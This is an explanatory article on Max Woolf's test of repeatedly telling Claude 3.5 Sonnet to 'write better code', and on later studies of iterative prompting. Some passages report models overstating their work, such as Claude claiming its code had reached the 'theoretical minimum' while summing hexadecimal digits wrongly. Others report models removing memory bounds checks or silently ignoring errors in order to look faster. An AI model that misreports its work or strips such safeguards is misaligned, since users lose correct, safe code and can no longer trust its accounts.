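# Max Woolf's test of repeatedly telling a language model to "write better code"

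## The task and the first run: four requests to "write better code"

In January 2025, the data scientist Max Woolf tested whether a large language model (LLM) improves its code when a user only repeats "write better code". He gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a small Python problem and timed the code it wrote on his laptop. He then sent "write better code" four times and timed each new version. The last version ran about a hundred times faster than the first, but it also included monitoring tools and a shutdown routine he hadn't requested. Woolf published the code and the full conversation in *Can LLMs write better code if you keep asking them to "write better code"?* (2025).

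Woolf was a Senior Data Scientist at BuzzFeed who used LLMs heavily but had reservations about them. In a later post on his working habits, Woolf (2025) says he had worked on text generation for about a decade, from small character-by-character networks through GPT-2 and GPT-3 to ChatGPT. He disliked assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which suggest code while the programmer types, because he had to keep switching between writing and reviewing, and he estimated that they gave him roughly no net gain in productivity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made him reconsider because it followed instructions unusually closely. The tagline of his January 2 post ends "I want AI to write FASTER CODE".

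Woolf's method came from a joke that began in November 2023, after ChatGPT gained the ability to make pictures with the image model DALL-E 3. Users would generate an image and then repeatedly ask for more of some quality. BGR's *ChatGPT 'Make It More' Trend Goes Viral* shows a bowl of ramen that gets steadily spicier. Complex's *People Are Using AI to Generate Bizarre Images of Angry Croissants* (2023) noted that such sequences tend to end in outer space. Woolf had seen the same drift whatever the starting picture. He thought the images were dull, but he was interested that such a vague instruction had a visible and roughly fitting effect. Code seemed a better test because it has to obey strict rules and anyone can time how fast it runs. He also wanted to know what code's equivalent of outer space would be.

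### The problem and the set-up

Woolf wrote the problem himself because LLMs have probably trained on the exercises from LeetCode and HackerRank, sites where programmers practise for job interviews, and a model could simply reproduce a memorised solution. He wanted a problem that a novice could solve and an expert could solve with much faster code. He asked for Python code that takes a list of one million random integers between 1 and 100,000 and finds the difference between the smallest and the largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. For example, if the smallest such number in the list were 4,899 (4 + 8 + 9 + 9 = 30) and the largest were 98,760, the answer would be 93,861.

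Woolf sent the request to claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 through Anthropic's API, the interface other programs use to reach the model, with the temperature set to 0. An LLM produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, and the temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model takes the most probable token every time, or very nearly. Anthropic's API reference from early 2025 gives a default of 1.0 and warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) reports that when five LLMs configured to be deterministic were tested on eight tasks, with ten runs each, accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

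Woolf's conversation is a single sample, taken under the most repeatable conditions available. Nobody can now repeat it the same way through Anthropic. The company retired this version of the model on October 28, 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*, and the API version of October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting.

Claude's first answer was the program most beginners would write. One function adds up the digits of a number. Another generates the million random numbers, goes through them one by one, and compares each number whose digits sum to 30 with the smallest and largest found so far. It also handles the case where no number qualifies. Woolf judged the code correct. Its obvious weakness is the line `sum(int(digit) for digit in str(n))`, which Python has to run a million times, each time turning the number into text and then turning each character back into a number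 before adding.

On Woolf's M3 Pro MacBook Pro the program took 657 milliseconds on average. That is the baseline for everything that follows: a speedup of 10x means a tenth of that time. (As written, the function draws its own random numbers before searching them, so the 657 milliseconds presumably cover both jobs, and some of the later gains may come from producing the test data faster.)

### Why a bare follow-up changes anything

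The prompt "write better code" doesn't say what was wrong with the code, so it isn't obvious that it should have any effect. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a short post with the same title as Woolf's, admitted that he used to find the effect "completely surprising". He explains that an LLM keeps no memory between requests, so the user's software resends the whole conversation each time, including the problem, the code so far and the new instruction. The model processes all of this as a fresh task that amounts to "here is some code, suggest ways to improve it", and it hardly matters that the same model wrote the code.

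Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface in the same terms. Developers send the full history with every request, and the earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. (A newer feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers keep a conversation for a few minutes.) With the temperature at 0, sending the original question again would have produced much the same program. A round is one follow-up and the code that came back. Nearly all the change from one round to the next therefore came from the growing text of the conversation, with little due to chance.

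That text contained no measurements. Claude could not run its code, and Woolf's three-word follow-up did not include his timings or the error messages he got. Each new version was a prediction, from the code alone, of what an improved program would look like. Willison's account explains why a vague follow-up gets a revision, but the revision is not necessarily faster, and one of the four was slower than the version before it.

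Each request to improve the code included all of Claude's previous attempts. Willison explains in another post that the context consists of every message and reply in the current thread, and that only a new conversation resets it. *Repeated "write better code" prompts can make AI-generated code 100x faster*, from the news site The Decoder, therefore goes too far in saying that the model comes to the code each time "with fresh eyes", free of its previous attempts. Woolf's run fits Willison's account better, because Claude reorganised the program into a class in the first round, and the later rounds kept that structure and added to it.

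### The four rounds

Dividing the baseline by the speedups that Woolf measured gives the approximate times here.

| Version | Main changes | Ran as written? | Speedup | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Plain loop, digits added by way of text | Yes | 1x | 657 ms |
| Round 1 | Integer arithmetic, table of digit sums | Yes | 2.7x | about 240 ms |
| Round 2 | NumPy, parallel processes | No, two faults | 5.1x after repair | about 130 ms |
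| Round 3 | More classes, return to text conversion | Yes | 4.1x | about 160 ms |
| Round 4 | Numba, asyncio, "enterprise" features | Yes | 100x | about 6 ms |

In round 1 Claude rewrote the program as a class, Python's way of bundling data with the functions that work on it, and made two improvements. The first was to get the digits by arithmetic, without converting the number to text. Dividing 4,899 by 10 leaves a remainder of 9, which is the last digit, and a quotient of 489. Dividing 489 by 10 gives the next digit, and so on until nothing remains. The second was a lookup table. The new code calculates the digit sum of every number from 1 to 100,000 once, stores the results in a compact array and then looks them up as needed. Since the program draws a million numbers from only 100,000 possible values, this cuts the number of digit sums it calculates from a million to 100,000. But the program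 still drew and checked its million numbers one at a time in ordinary Python, and the speedup was a modest 2.7x.

In round 2, Claude rewrote that loop using NumPy, a Python library for working on whole arrays of numbers. The programmer writes a single operation, such as multiplying one array by another, and precompiled C code applies it to each element, so Python doesn't have to interpret every step. NumPy's documentation calls this vectorization. Claude built the table by taking the last digit of all hundred thousand numbers at once, adding those digits to the running totals, dropping the last digit from every number, and repeating until only zeros were left. The test for that stopping point, which Woolf called "galaxy-brain code", works. Claude also used NumPy to draw the random numbers in bulk and pick out the ones whose table entry was 30.

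The other change in round 2 was parallel processing. The problem splits up easily because the smallest number in the whole list is the smallest of the minimums of its parts, and the same goes for the largest. Claude cut the million numbers into ten chunks and gave them to separate processes, which are independent copies of Python that can run on different processor cores at the same time. But the processes take time to start and to send their results back to the main program, and the code no longer runs unchanged in an interactive notebook, where data scientists do much of their work.

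The program also crashed. The function that handled each chunk returned a generator, an object that produces its values one by one on demand, and Python cannot package a generator for transfer between processes. The generator was unnecessary, so Woolf had the function return the array itself. A second error came from mixing 8-bit and 32-bit arrays, and he made them all 32-bit. The program then ran, at 5.1x, but this result includes Woolf's repairs to Claude's code. A user who could not read the error messages would have been left with a broken program after asking for improvements to a working one.

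Claude introduced its round 3 answer as an "even more sophisticated and optimized version". Woolf found no significant algorithmic improvement in it and one regression: the code again converted numbers to strings to sum their digits, as the very first answer had. Claude had also added more structure around the calculation, including a new class that mostly subtracted the smallest number from the largest. The code ran without repairs and reached a 4.1x speedup, slightly less than the repaired version from round 2. Woolf began to think that the method had reached diminishing returns.

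In round 4, Claude wrote a version that it described as having "cutting-edge optimizations and enterprise-level features". The important addition was probably Numba, a library that compiles a Python function to machine code when the program first calls it (just-in-time compilation). The programmer only has to add one line above the function. A plain loop over digits, which is slow in ordinary Python, then runs at roughly the speed of C, and with the right setting Numba also spreads the loop over the processor's cores without starting extra copies of Python. For the rest of the work, Claude replaced the separate processes with asyncio, a standard Python library that switches between tasks inside one process. Woolf liked that choice because it works in a notebook, although he suspected that asyncio and Numba overlapped and that one of them was unnecessary.

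The program ran without changes in about 6 milliseconds, a 100x speedup. Woolf conceded that his guess about diminishing returns had "aged very poorly".

Woolf wondered whether Numba had been "the secret all along", which seems likely, but in this run he didn't remove the changes one at a time to check. The speedups over the four rounds were 2.7, 5.1, 4.1 and 100 times, so someone who stopped after round 3 would have reported that the trick makes code about five times faster and then stalls. A user couldn't have predicted the fourth result from the first three, or known from the fourth whether a fifth round would bring another leap or another crash. The final time of 6 milliseconds was also far from the limit for this problem, since Claude had missed much faster methods.

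The round 4 code, which was too long for Woolf to print in his post, did contain enterprise features. It logged structured metrics for Prometheus, a system companies use to monitor services that run around the clock. It had a signal handler, which lets a program shut down tidily when it is forced to stop. It also displayed its benchmark results in a formatted table, which Woolf admitted was pretty. The calculation finishes in six thousandths of a second and did not need these additions. Programmers call this over-engineering. Earlier rounds had shown smaller signs of it, such as a progress bar in round 2.

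Woolf's answer to the question about outer space was that code, pushed far enough, goes "enterprise". In The Decoder's reading, the model had come to associate better code with corporate software. That may well be right, but one conversation about one problem is weak evidence of what a model has learned. A human contractor might also start adding features if a client sent back working code four times with the same three words and no specific complaint.

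Woolf mostly blamed his own wording. He thought the code had improved, but in hindsight "better" was "far too open ended". He had wanted a faster algorithm, but some programmers would also count logging, tidy shutdowns and extra classes as better. So he started a new conversation with explicit instructions about what to optimise and what to leave out, and got much shorter code.

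## The second run: explicit instructions, faster code and wrong answers

For the second run, Woolf kept the same model and problem but changed nearly everything else he said to Claude. He began with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In it, he required all code to be "fully optimized", which he defined as scaling as well as possible in running time and memory, using parallel processing and whole-array operations where they fit, following Python's style conventions (for example, by reusing code instead of repeating it), and containing nothing the problem didn't strictly need. The last requirement would rule out the monitoring tools and shutdown routine of the first run. He ended the system prompt by threatening a $100 fine for code that fell short.

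Woolf also added a sentence to the problem asking Claude to plan all the necessary optimisations before writing any code. He replaced the follow-up "write better code" with "Your code is not fully optimized, and you have been fined $100" and a request for more optimisation. He joked that this was "incentive alignment", not gaslighting.

It is reasonable to expect some of these changes to help. A plan that mentions Numba becomes part of the text the model works from, which makes a program that uses Numba more likely. The definition named parallel and whole-array processing, which the first run reached only in round 2. But Woolf made all the changes at once and ran the new conversation only once, so we can't tell from his test which changes helped or whether any did harm. To find out, he would have had to repeat the conversation many times, leaving out a different element each time.

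### Do threats and rewards work?

Woolf had doubts about the fine. In early 2024 he had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for stories of exactly 200 characters, in prompts that promised tips, concert tickets or world peace, or threatened fines, unemployment or death. Some of these prompts brought the lengths closer to 200, but most of the differences could have been chance. He then had GPT-4 write short news articles under a hundred combinations of promise and threat, and then grade them. The grades showed no pattern, and one of the best articles came from a prompt with neither a promise nor a threat. He called the results inconclusive.

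Researchers have since run much larger tests. The closest in subject to Woolf's is *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which added different kinds of persuasion before programming tasks and compared them with a plain request. The threat warned of "very negative consequences" if the work was not up to the highest standard. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 short programming problems, it made correct solutions slightly less common and security warnings slightly more common. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from software projects, the wording made no significant difference to correctness. The study covered five models whose weights anyone can download, so it did not include Claude, and it did not measure how fast the code ran.

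A threatened loss of money is closer to Woolf's wording. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested such a threat on about 1,300 tasks, roughly a twelfth of which involved programming or technology. GPT-4o's answers grew from 512 to 598 tokens on average, but their rating slipped from 5.77 to 5.64 out of 7, which is not the kind of improvement Woolf was after. GPT-4o also rated the answers, which is a weakness of the study.

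Promised rewards have done no better. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models, including several versions of Claude, 50 cents for each correct answer to puzzles such as sums and Sudoku. The models got 68.6% right with the offer and 68.1% when the prompt said there was no pay. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave models writing tasks and told each one that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked highly in earlier choices. Judges preferred these texts to ones written for a low-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is about chance. Yet simply urging the models to do well improved the writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

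Woolf also said that being cold and "robotic" to LLMs makes them perform better. The evidence on tone is mixed. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, but the study used only 50 questions. A later paper with the same main title (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared three other models and found mostly insignificant differences, which tended to favour neutral or very polite prompts over very rude ones.

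None of these studies tested a $100 fine for slow code on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but together they make it more likely that Woolf's gains came from spelling out what he wanted than from the fine.

### From 59x to 95x

Claude's first answer began with the plan Woolf had asked for. It proposed going through the list once, getting the digits by arithmetic, compiling the functions with Numba and drawing the random numbers with NumPy. The program that followed was short and correct, and it ran in 11.2 milliseconds, 59 times as fast as the baseline.

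This answer also gives some support to Woolf's suspicion that Numba was responsible for the first run's speedup. Its code was a plain loop that Numba compiled to machine code, with no table of digit sums and no parallel processing. This suggests that compilation accounts for a large part of the gain in both runs, though the comparison isn't controlled.

In round 1 Claude switched on Numba's parallel mode, which the first answer had left off. It also split the list among separate processes, as it had in round 2 of the first run. The speedup fell to 9.1x, a run time of about 72 milliseconds. Woolf thought this was probably because every new process had to compile the Numba functions again. Claude had added a warm-up step that compiles the functions on a small array before the timing starts, but that doesn't help if new processes repeat the compilation. Claude had also rewritten the digit sum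 using operations on individual bits. Woolf thought this looked odd, tested it, and found that it gave wrong sums.

He nevertheless sent the same message about the fine, without mentioning the wrong sums. In round 2 Claude went back to a lookup table, still filled with wrong sums, and tried to process the list 32 numbers at a time. The program failed because Numba's parallel loop can only advance one step at a time, a restriction that Woolf found barely documented. He turned the parallel mode off, and the code reached a 65x speedup, running in about 10 milliseconds. An ordinary Python loop fills the table once, when the program loads. That loop would probably take longer than 10 milliseconds, so Woolf's figure most likely leaves it out. Leaving it out is reasonable for a function called many times, but someone who ran the program once would wait longer.

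In round 3, Claude dropped the groups of 32 and built a table that marked each number from 1 to 100,000 as qualifying or not. The code stopped adding a number's digits once the total passed 30. While filling the table, it also recorded the smallest and largest qualifying numbers in the whole range, but used them only as starting values for the search. This version crashed too, because Claude had created the table outside a compiled function and then tried to fill it from inside one, where Numba treats such arrays as read-only. After Woolf moved the creation of the table into a compiled function, the speedup rose to 100x.

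After the next request, Claude replied that the code had reached the "theoretical minimum time complexity possible for this problem". In a narrow sense this had been true from the beginning, because time complexity describes how running time grows with the length of the list, and even the beginner's program from the first run goes through the list only once. The hundredfold gain came from making each step faster.

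For round 4, Woolf changed his prompt to tell Claude about the digit-sum error and ask for a fix. Claude restored the ordinary decimal arithmetic and changed nothing else, so the fault with the read-only table remained. With Woolf's own fix for that fault still in place, the program now gave correct answers at a 95x speedup. He blamed the small loss of speed on the slower arithmetic, but the difference is about a third of a millisecond and could also be noise.

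### The wrong digits

The bug came from a shortcut that works for hexadecimal (base 16) digits but not for decimal ones. Finding decimal digits by repeatedly dividing by 10 is fairly slow. Computers store numbers in binary and can cut off the last four binary digits (bits) very quickly. Four bits can hold sixteen different values, so cutting them off is the same as dividing by 16. The remainders are the number's hexadecimal digits, where the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15.

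Take 3,999, whose decimal digits add up to 3 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 30. Claude's code handled it like this:

- 3,999 divided by 16 is 249, remainder 15.
- 249 divided by 16 is 15, remainder 9.
- 15 divided by 16 is 0, remainder 15.

In hexadecimal, 3,999 is F9F, whose digits add up to 15 + 9 + 15 = 39, so the program rejects the smallest number it should accept. Instead it accepts 255, whose decimal digits add up to only 12, because 255 is FF in hexadecimal and 15 + 15 = 30. At the other end of the range it accepts 99,990, whose decimal digits add up to 36, because that number is 18696 in hexadecimal and 1 + 8 + 6 + 9 + 6 = 30.

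A list of a million random numbers will almost always include 255, 3,999, 99,930 and 99,990. When it does, the faulty program returns 99,990 − 255 = 99,735, but the right answer is 99,930 − 3,999 = 95,931.

The wrong answer, 99,735, does not look suspicious, because it is a positive number of about the expected size and the program prints it without an error message. In round 2, Woolf wondered whether he had missed something, until he worked out that the code was adding hexadecimal digits and called it a "complete hallucination". The speedups for rounds 1 to 3 were therefore measured on code that solves a different problem. Correcting the error hardly changes the round 3 speedup, which is 95x in the corrected version.

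### The two runs compared

Woolf reported no wrong answers in the first run. The speedups below include his repairs wherever a program did not run unaided.

| Version | First run: speedup | Ran unaided? | Right answer? | Second run: speedup | Ran unaided? | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1x | Yes | Yes | 59x | Yes | Yes |
| Round 1 | 2.7x | Yes | Yes | 9.1x | Yes | No |
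| Round 2 | 5.1x | No | Yes, after repair | 65x | No | No |
| Round 3 | 4.1x | Yes | Yes | 100x | No | No |
| Round 4 | 100x | Yes | Yes | 95x | No | Yes, after repair |

The explicit instructions brought most of the gain at once. Claude's first answer was correct and achieved a 59x speedup, whereas in the first run a user would have needed four follow-ups to do better. The code was also far shorter, but Woolf's description of it as "orders of magnitude less code" must be an exaggeration, because the round 3 program has about forty lines and a hundred times that would be four thousand.

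The final speeds were nearly equal, at 95x and 100x. After four follow-ups, the second run's correct code was less than twice as fast as its first answer, and Woolf had to diagnose the wrong digits and two obscure Numba faults to get it working. For most purposes, cutting the run time from 11 milliseconds to 7 would not justify that much debugging.

The Decoder concluded from Woolf's chart of the two runs that targeted prompts carry "an increased risk of bugs". That fits what happened, but one conversation of each kind can't establish a rate. Claude made the digit-sum error in round 1 and carried it into the next two rounds, so the three wrong answers come from a single mistake, which it might not have made in another conversation. Still, it's plausible that asking for more speed after the easy improvements are gone leads a model to use tricks that look like expert code. Bit manipulation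 is common in highly optimised programs, and Claude used it where it didn't apply.

### What Woolf concluded in January 2025

Woolf argued that LLMs drift towards average code unless the user guides them, because training a model to predict the next token favours what is typical. The first answer in each run supports him, since the bare request got a beginner's program and the detailed one got compiled code. But Claude also eventually used Numba in the first run, with no guidance beyond "better". It could evidently produce fast code without detailed instructions. The instructions mainly made it do so sooner. Woolf's explanation about training may be right, but neither run tests it.

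He also wrote that the explicit prompts had improved performance "much more rapidly and consistently". "Rapidly" is fair, but "consistently" is hard to reconcile with the second run's drop from 59x to 9.1x in its first round, which was far larger than the first run's drop from 5.1x to 4.1x.

His claim that LLMs offer useful ideas even when their code doesn't work holds up better. Woolf had never used Numba, because as a data scientist he had learned to use NumPy when he needed speed, but he now considered adding Numba to his usual tools. The fastest programs in both runs used it. Such a suggestion is useful even if the program crashes, provided the user can separate it from the bad ones. In round 1 of the second run, the useful parallel setting came in the same answer as the useless extra processes and the hexadecimal sums.

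This led Woolf to argue that LLMs would not replace software engineers soon, because recognising a good idea takes "a strong engineering background". Five of the ten programs in the two runs ran unaided and gave the right answer, and only one of those five came from the second run. Someone had to deal with the rest, but the faults called for different kinds of skill. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, though repairing the Numba faults took patience and some knowledge of the library. The digit-sum error gave no outward sign, but a user who didn't understand bits could still have caught it by comparing the slow baseline program's answer, 95,931, with the fast program's, 99,735.

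Woolf's test also did not measure how much of the repair work Claude could have done, because he fixed the crashes himself and did not send back the error messages. He described a fault to Claude only once, in round 4, and Claude corrected it on the first attempt. Woolf revised his view in 2026 after working with coding agents, which can run their own code.

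## What readers and a controlled study found in 2025

The code was about a hundred times faster by the end of both runs, but Claude had missed several better methods. Woolf named two of them at the end of his post. Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, soon found others, including one that makes the answer almost a constant.

Woolf had expected Claude to remove duplicates. A list of a million numbers with only 100,000 possible values must contain at least 900,000 repeats, and a repeat can't change the smallest or largest match. Python can remove them with a single call. The complaint that Claude didn't do this is slightly unfair, because the lookup table from round 1 of the first run already saves most of the same work.

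His other idea was to sort the list and search inwards from both ends, stopping at the first match on each side. In a typical list, the search from the bottom would check about 40,000 numbers and the search from the top about 700. Woolf conceded that sorting a million numbers is slow and that whole-array operations are more practical.

### Compare first, add digits later

The top-voted comment on Hacker News proposed a simpler change, which was to add up a number's digits only if it is smaller than the smallest match found so far or larger than the largest. The program already keeps track of those two matches, and a number between them can't replace either one. Claude's first program added up every number's digits before making this comparison.

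With this change, the program adds up the digits of a little over 40,000 numbers instead of a million. The smallest number whose digits add up to 30 is 3,999, because three digits add up to at most 27 and a four-digit number must start with at least 3. The largest is 99,930, because three leading nines leave 3 for the last two digits. Once the program has found both, it needs digit sums only for the 3,998 numbers below the first and the 70 above the second, which are about 4% of the range. It checks a somewhat larger share before then, but the gap between its smallest and largest matches widens quickly because about 3% of all numbers qualify.

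On the commenter's M1 MacBook Pro, this cut the running time from about 550 milliseconds to 70. He had first posted figures that were ten times too low, so he wrote that the trick nearly matched Woolf's Numba code. He corrected them after another reader found them implausible. At 70 milliseconds, the program is roughly six to ten times slower than the Numba versions, though it ran on an older laptop. The change still made it nearly eight times faster, with no new library and almost no new code.

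Another shortcut uses remainders. A number and its digit sum always leave the same remainder when divided by 9, because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1. A digit sum of 30 leaves 3, so the program can skip the eight out of nine numbers that don't. Readers disagreed about whether this would save time, because division is slow. But the test takes only one division, while adding up five digits by arithmetic takes several.

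### An almost constant answer

The reader who had questioned the timings also pointed out that the answer is almost always 95,931. Each draw misses 3,999 with probability 99,999/100,000, so the chance that a million independent draws all miss it is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about e⁻¹⁰ (0.000045). The same holds for 99,930, so about one list in 11,000 lacks at least one of the two numbers. In the other 99.99% of cases, the answer is their difference, 95,931.

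A program can therefore look for these two numbers first. On average, each turns up about a tenth of the way through the list. On this reader's machine, a plain program took 1.6 seconds, one that compared numbers before adding their digits took 0.12 seconds, and one that looked for the two extremes took 0.0004 seconds. The last was about 4,000 times as fast as the reader's plain program, while Woolf's best was 100 times as fast as his own starting point. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the machines and starting programs differ and the 0.0004 seconds almost certainly leaves out the time taken to create the list.

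Some readers suggested skipping the list altogether. One jokingly proposed returning 95,931 every time and accepting some wrong answers. Another worked out how to draw a random answer with the right probabilities without creating the numbers. Neither solves the problem as stated, because it begins "Given a list", so the code has to work on whatever list it receives. The search for the extremes meets this requirement. No number in the range below 3,999 or above 99,930 has digit sum 30, so if both are present the answer is certain. If either is missing, the program falls back on a full search. The result is therefore correct for every list of numbers between 1 and 100,000, and randomness affects only how often the full search is needed.

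Claude came close to this in round 3 of the second run, when its code recorded the two extremes (wrongly, because of the hexadecimal error) but still searched the entire list.

Readers also tried the problem on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. One of them got the obvious loop, even after asking for tricks that would make the common case fast. But when the reader asked for the function's most probable result, o1 worked it out and could then rewrite the program around it. It put the chance of an exception at 0.000045, about half the true value, because that figure covers only one of the two extremes that could be missing. Another reader objected that the question had already supplied the hard part. A third reported that o1 found the shortcut after being told only that a further significant optimisation was possible. These were isolated attempts, but they suggest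 that the model could do the mathematics and usually didn't apply it unprompted.

### What a single problem can show

A Carnegie Mellon University computer science teacher who posts as dgacmu wrote the top-voted comment and expanded it into a blog post, *LLMs and Code Optimization* (2025). He worked on the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in Python and in Rust, a language that compiles to fast machine code. He found the models "quite decent" in Python at general techniques such as parallel processing and NumPy, somewhat less so in Rust, and much weaker at improving the algorithm itself. GPT-4o suggested a faster random number generator, an easy and effective change, only when he asked for it very specifically.

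Like Claude, the second model found techniques that suit almost any slow Python program but missed those that depend on the particular numbers in this problem. One reader of the follow-up also blamed the method, arguing that a programmer might list several possible optimisations and try each separately, but a model that keeps revising its last answer has to choose one and build on it. That fits Woolf's second run, in which Claude carried the wrong digit sums through three rounds.

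The random number generator also matters for Woolf's own speedups, because his baseline probably includes the time to generate the numbers. In the second run, the search function receives a list of numbers that has already been generated. If Woolf timed only that function, the later programs' times exclude that step.

Round 1 of the first run limits how much this could matter. That program drew its million numbers with the same slow Python call as the baseline and finished in about 240 milliseconds, so the drawing took no longer than that. The baseline therefore spent at least about 415 milliseconds on everything else. The second run's final program took about 7 milliseconds, which makes it at least 60 times faster even on the least favourable assumption. dgacmu thought that timing the drawing and leaving it out were both fair if every version was treated the same, but agreed that leaving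 it out would have made his own measurements clearer.

The choice of language matters more. Woolf acknowledged that programmers who need extreme speed don't usually choose Python. In the discussion of the follow-up post, a designer of Scalene, a tool that measures where Python programs spend their time, wrote that moving code to NumPy or similar libraries can easily make it hundreds of times faster. Much of a hundredfold speedup therefore reflects how slow plain Python is, and the same requests would have sped up a program already written in C far less.

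It is also unclear which humans would have done better. One reader doubted that many junior developers would find the shortcuts. dgacmu wanted to think that most Carnegie Mellon graduates could find them, but those graduates get a fair amount of training in algorithms. These comparisons also concern only one small puzzle.

### Twelve turns on fifty problems

The closest thing to a controlled version of the test came in September 2025, when Javaji, Gauri and Zhu published *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025). For the coding part they took 50 problems from DS-1000, a collection of data-science tasks in Python. They gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each conversation had twelve turns, made up of a first answer and eleven follow-ups with the same wording. Three of the wordings were vague and asked the model to improve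 the code, make it better or refine it. The other two asked for maximum execution speed or maximum readability. (The paper is inconsistent about the vague ones. In the main text they begin by telling the model that its code "can be better", and in the appendix that it "is good".)

The researchers ran the problem's tests on the code after every turn. Claude passed up to 90% of them at turn 1, before any follow-up, and GPT-OSS-20B also did best at the start. Their pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by turn 4. The two weaker models started lower and didn't recover either.

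The code also grew longer. When the follow-up was "make it better", Claude's programs had on average 9 times as many lines at turn 3 as at turn 1 and 44 times as many at turn 5, then stayed at about that length. "Refine it" ended at the same level, but "improve it" ended at 24 times. The specific requests led to less growth, about 14-fold for speed and 10-fold for readability. The "enterprise" features Woolf got were therefore not peculiar to one conversation. His second run also fits the pattern, since its explicit instructions kept the code short.

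Asking for speed also led Claude to write more over-engineered code, according to ratings by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini rated each program's "pragmatism" from 1 (absurdly over-engineered) to 10 (suited to the size of the problem), and Claude's average fell from 9.34 to 2.44 under the speed request. These ratings may sometimes penalize sensible changes, however. In one Llama conversation that the paper describes in detail, the rating dropped from 7 to 2 when Llama moved some repeated work out of a loop, which many programmers would consider sensible. The code still passed its tests at that turn and at ten of the twelve turns overall.

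Javaji and colleagues gave their models a much harder job than Woolf gave Claude, so their results don't establish that Woolf was lucky or that a fourth "write better code" normally ruins a program. From turn 2 on, each model received only its previous answer and the follow-up, without the original problem. In Woolf's test, Claude had the problem available every time. A model without the problem statement may rename or drop something that the tests require, with no way to restore it in later turns. In one of the two failures in the Llama conversation, for example, the program called a function that no longer existed. The missing problem statement may therefore explain part of the collapse, but the study has no comparison group that would show how much.

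The researchers in the larger study also didn't measure running time, the only outcome Woolf quantified, so it is unknown whether the requests for speed produced faster code.

Their mathematics results show that repetition can help. On 50 difficult problems, under the same restriction, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the twelve turns and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Asking for more detail on each step worked best. A written solution may contain more of the original question than code does, which could explain some of the difference between the mathematics and coding results.

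Another experiment kept the whole conversation. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, asked six models to work out 172 functions from examples of inputs and outputs. If the code matched the examples but was still wrong, the next request added examples on which it failed. The great majority of the eventual successes, over 95% in some cases, came in the first round. The task is quite different from making a program faster, and most of the models were small, but the result suggests that keeping the history does not by itself make later rounds productive.

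### Code that gets less safe

Tests of correctness can miss other kinds of damage. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten C and Java programs they had checked for security flaws and asked GPT-4o to revise each one ten times. One type of request was almost the same as Woolf's, with wordings such as "Make this code better." The others asked for speed, new features or better security.

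Flaws built up under all four kinds of request. The programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first revisions and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Requests for features led to 158 flaws in total, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to 67 and requests for security to 38. Requests for speed produced the most critical flaws. In one case GPT-4o began by removing the checks that stop a program from writing outside its allotted memory, which makes code faster. The study's headline figure is a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds. This is hard to interpret because the original programs supposedly had none, and the paper doesn't make clear what the rise is measured against.

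Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found a similar pattern with 24 programs in Python and Java. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, an automatic scanner found that 43.7% of the revised programs had more flaws than the originals. The rate was 44.5% for vague requests and 38.2% for requests for faster code. Newer models had lower rates, at 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but these count only serious flaws and can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's, which include minor ones.

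A separate review by Claude Opus 4.5 found reliability problems that the scanner had missed, such as unfinished functions, in 42.5% to 52.5% of the newer models' programs. In one example, a model asked to optimise performance replaced proper error handling with code that silently ignored errors. Such a program passes a speed test and may pass its ordinary tests too. Woolf's puzzle had no users, passwords or files, so it could not have exposed this kind of harm.

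Better instructions don't necessarily stop the decline. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 coding agents extended their own programs as the requirements changed, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5% of the runs. Asking for clean code reduced that share by up to about a third at the start, but it then grew just as fast. Unlike Claude in Woolf's test, the agents had to add features at every step, so some growth in length was unavoidable, but they could have added those features without increasing the redundant share.

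### Rounds that bring new information

Later rounds do help when they give the model new information, which Woolf's follow-ups almost never did. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five models revised their code in response to feedback on its security. On average, security improved by a net 6 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1 in the third.

The effect was larger where the feedback came from running the code. *KernelBench* (2025) tested whether models could write fast programs for graphics chips. After each attempt, it gave them error messages and measurements of how long each part of the program took. On its second level of difficulty, this feedback raised the share of DeepSeek-R1's programs that were both correct and faster than the standard version from 36% to 72%.

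## Woolf's return to the idea with coding agents in 2026

In May 2025 Woolf still doubted the value of coding agents, which edit files and run their own code in a loop. He found them unpredictable, expensive, and overhyped relative to his own results. By February 2026 he was using two of them to write faster versions of well-known machine-learning tools, with a procedure that grew out of "write better code". Woolf attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few days before Thanksgiving 2025.

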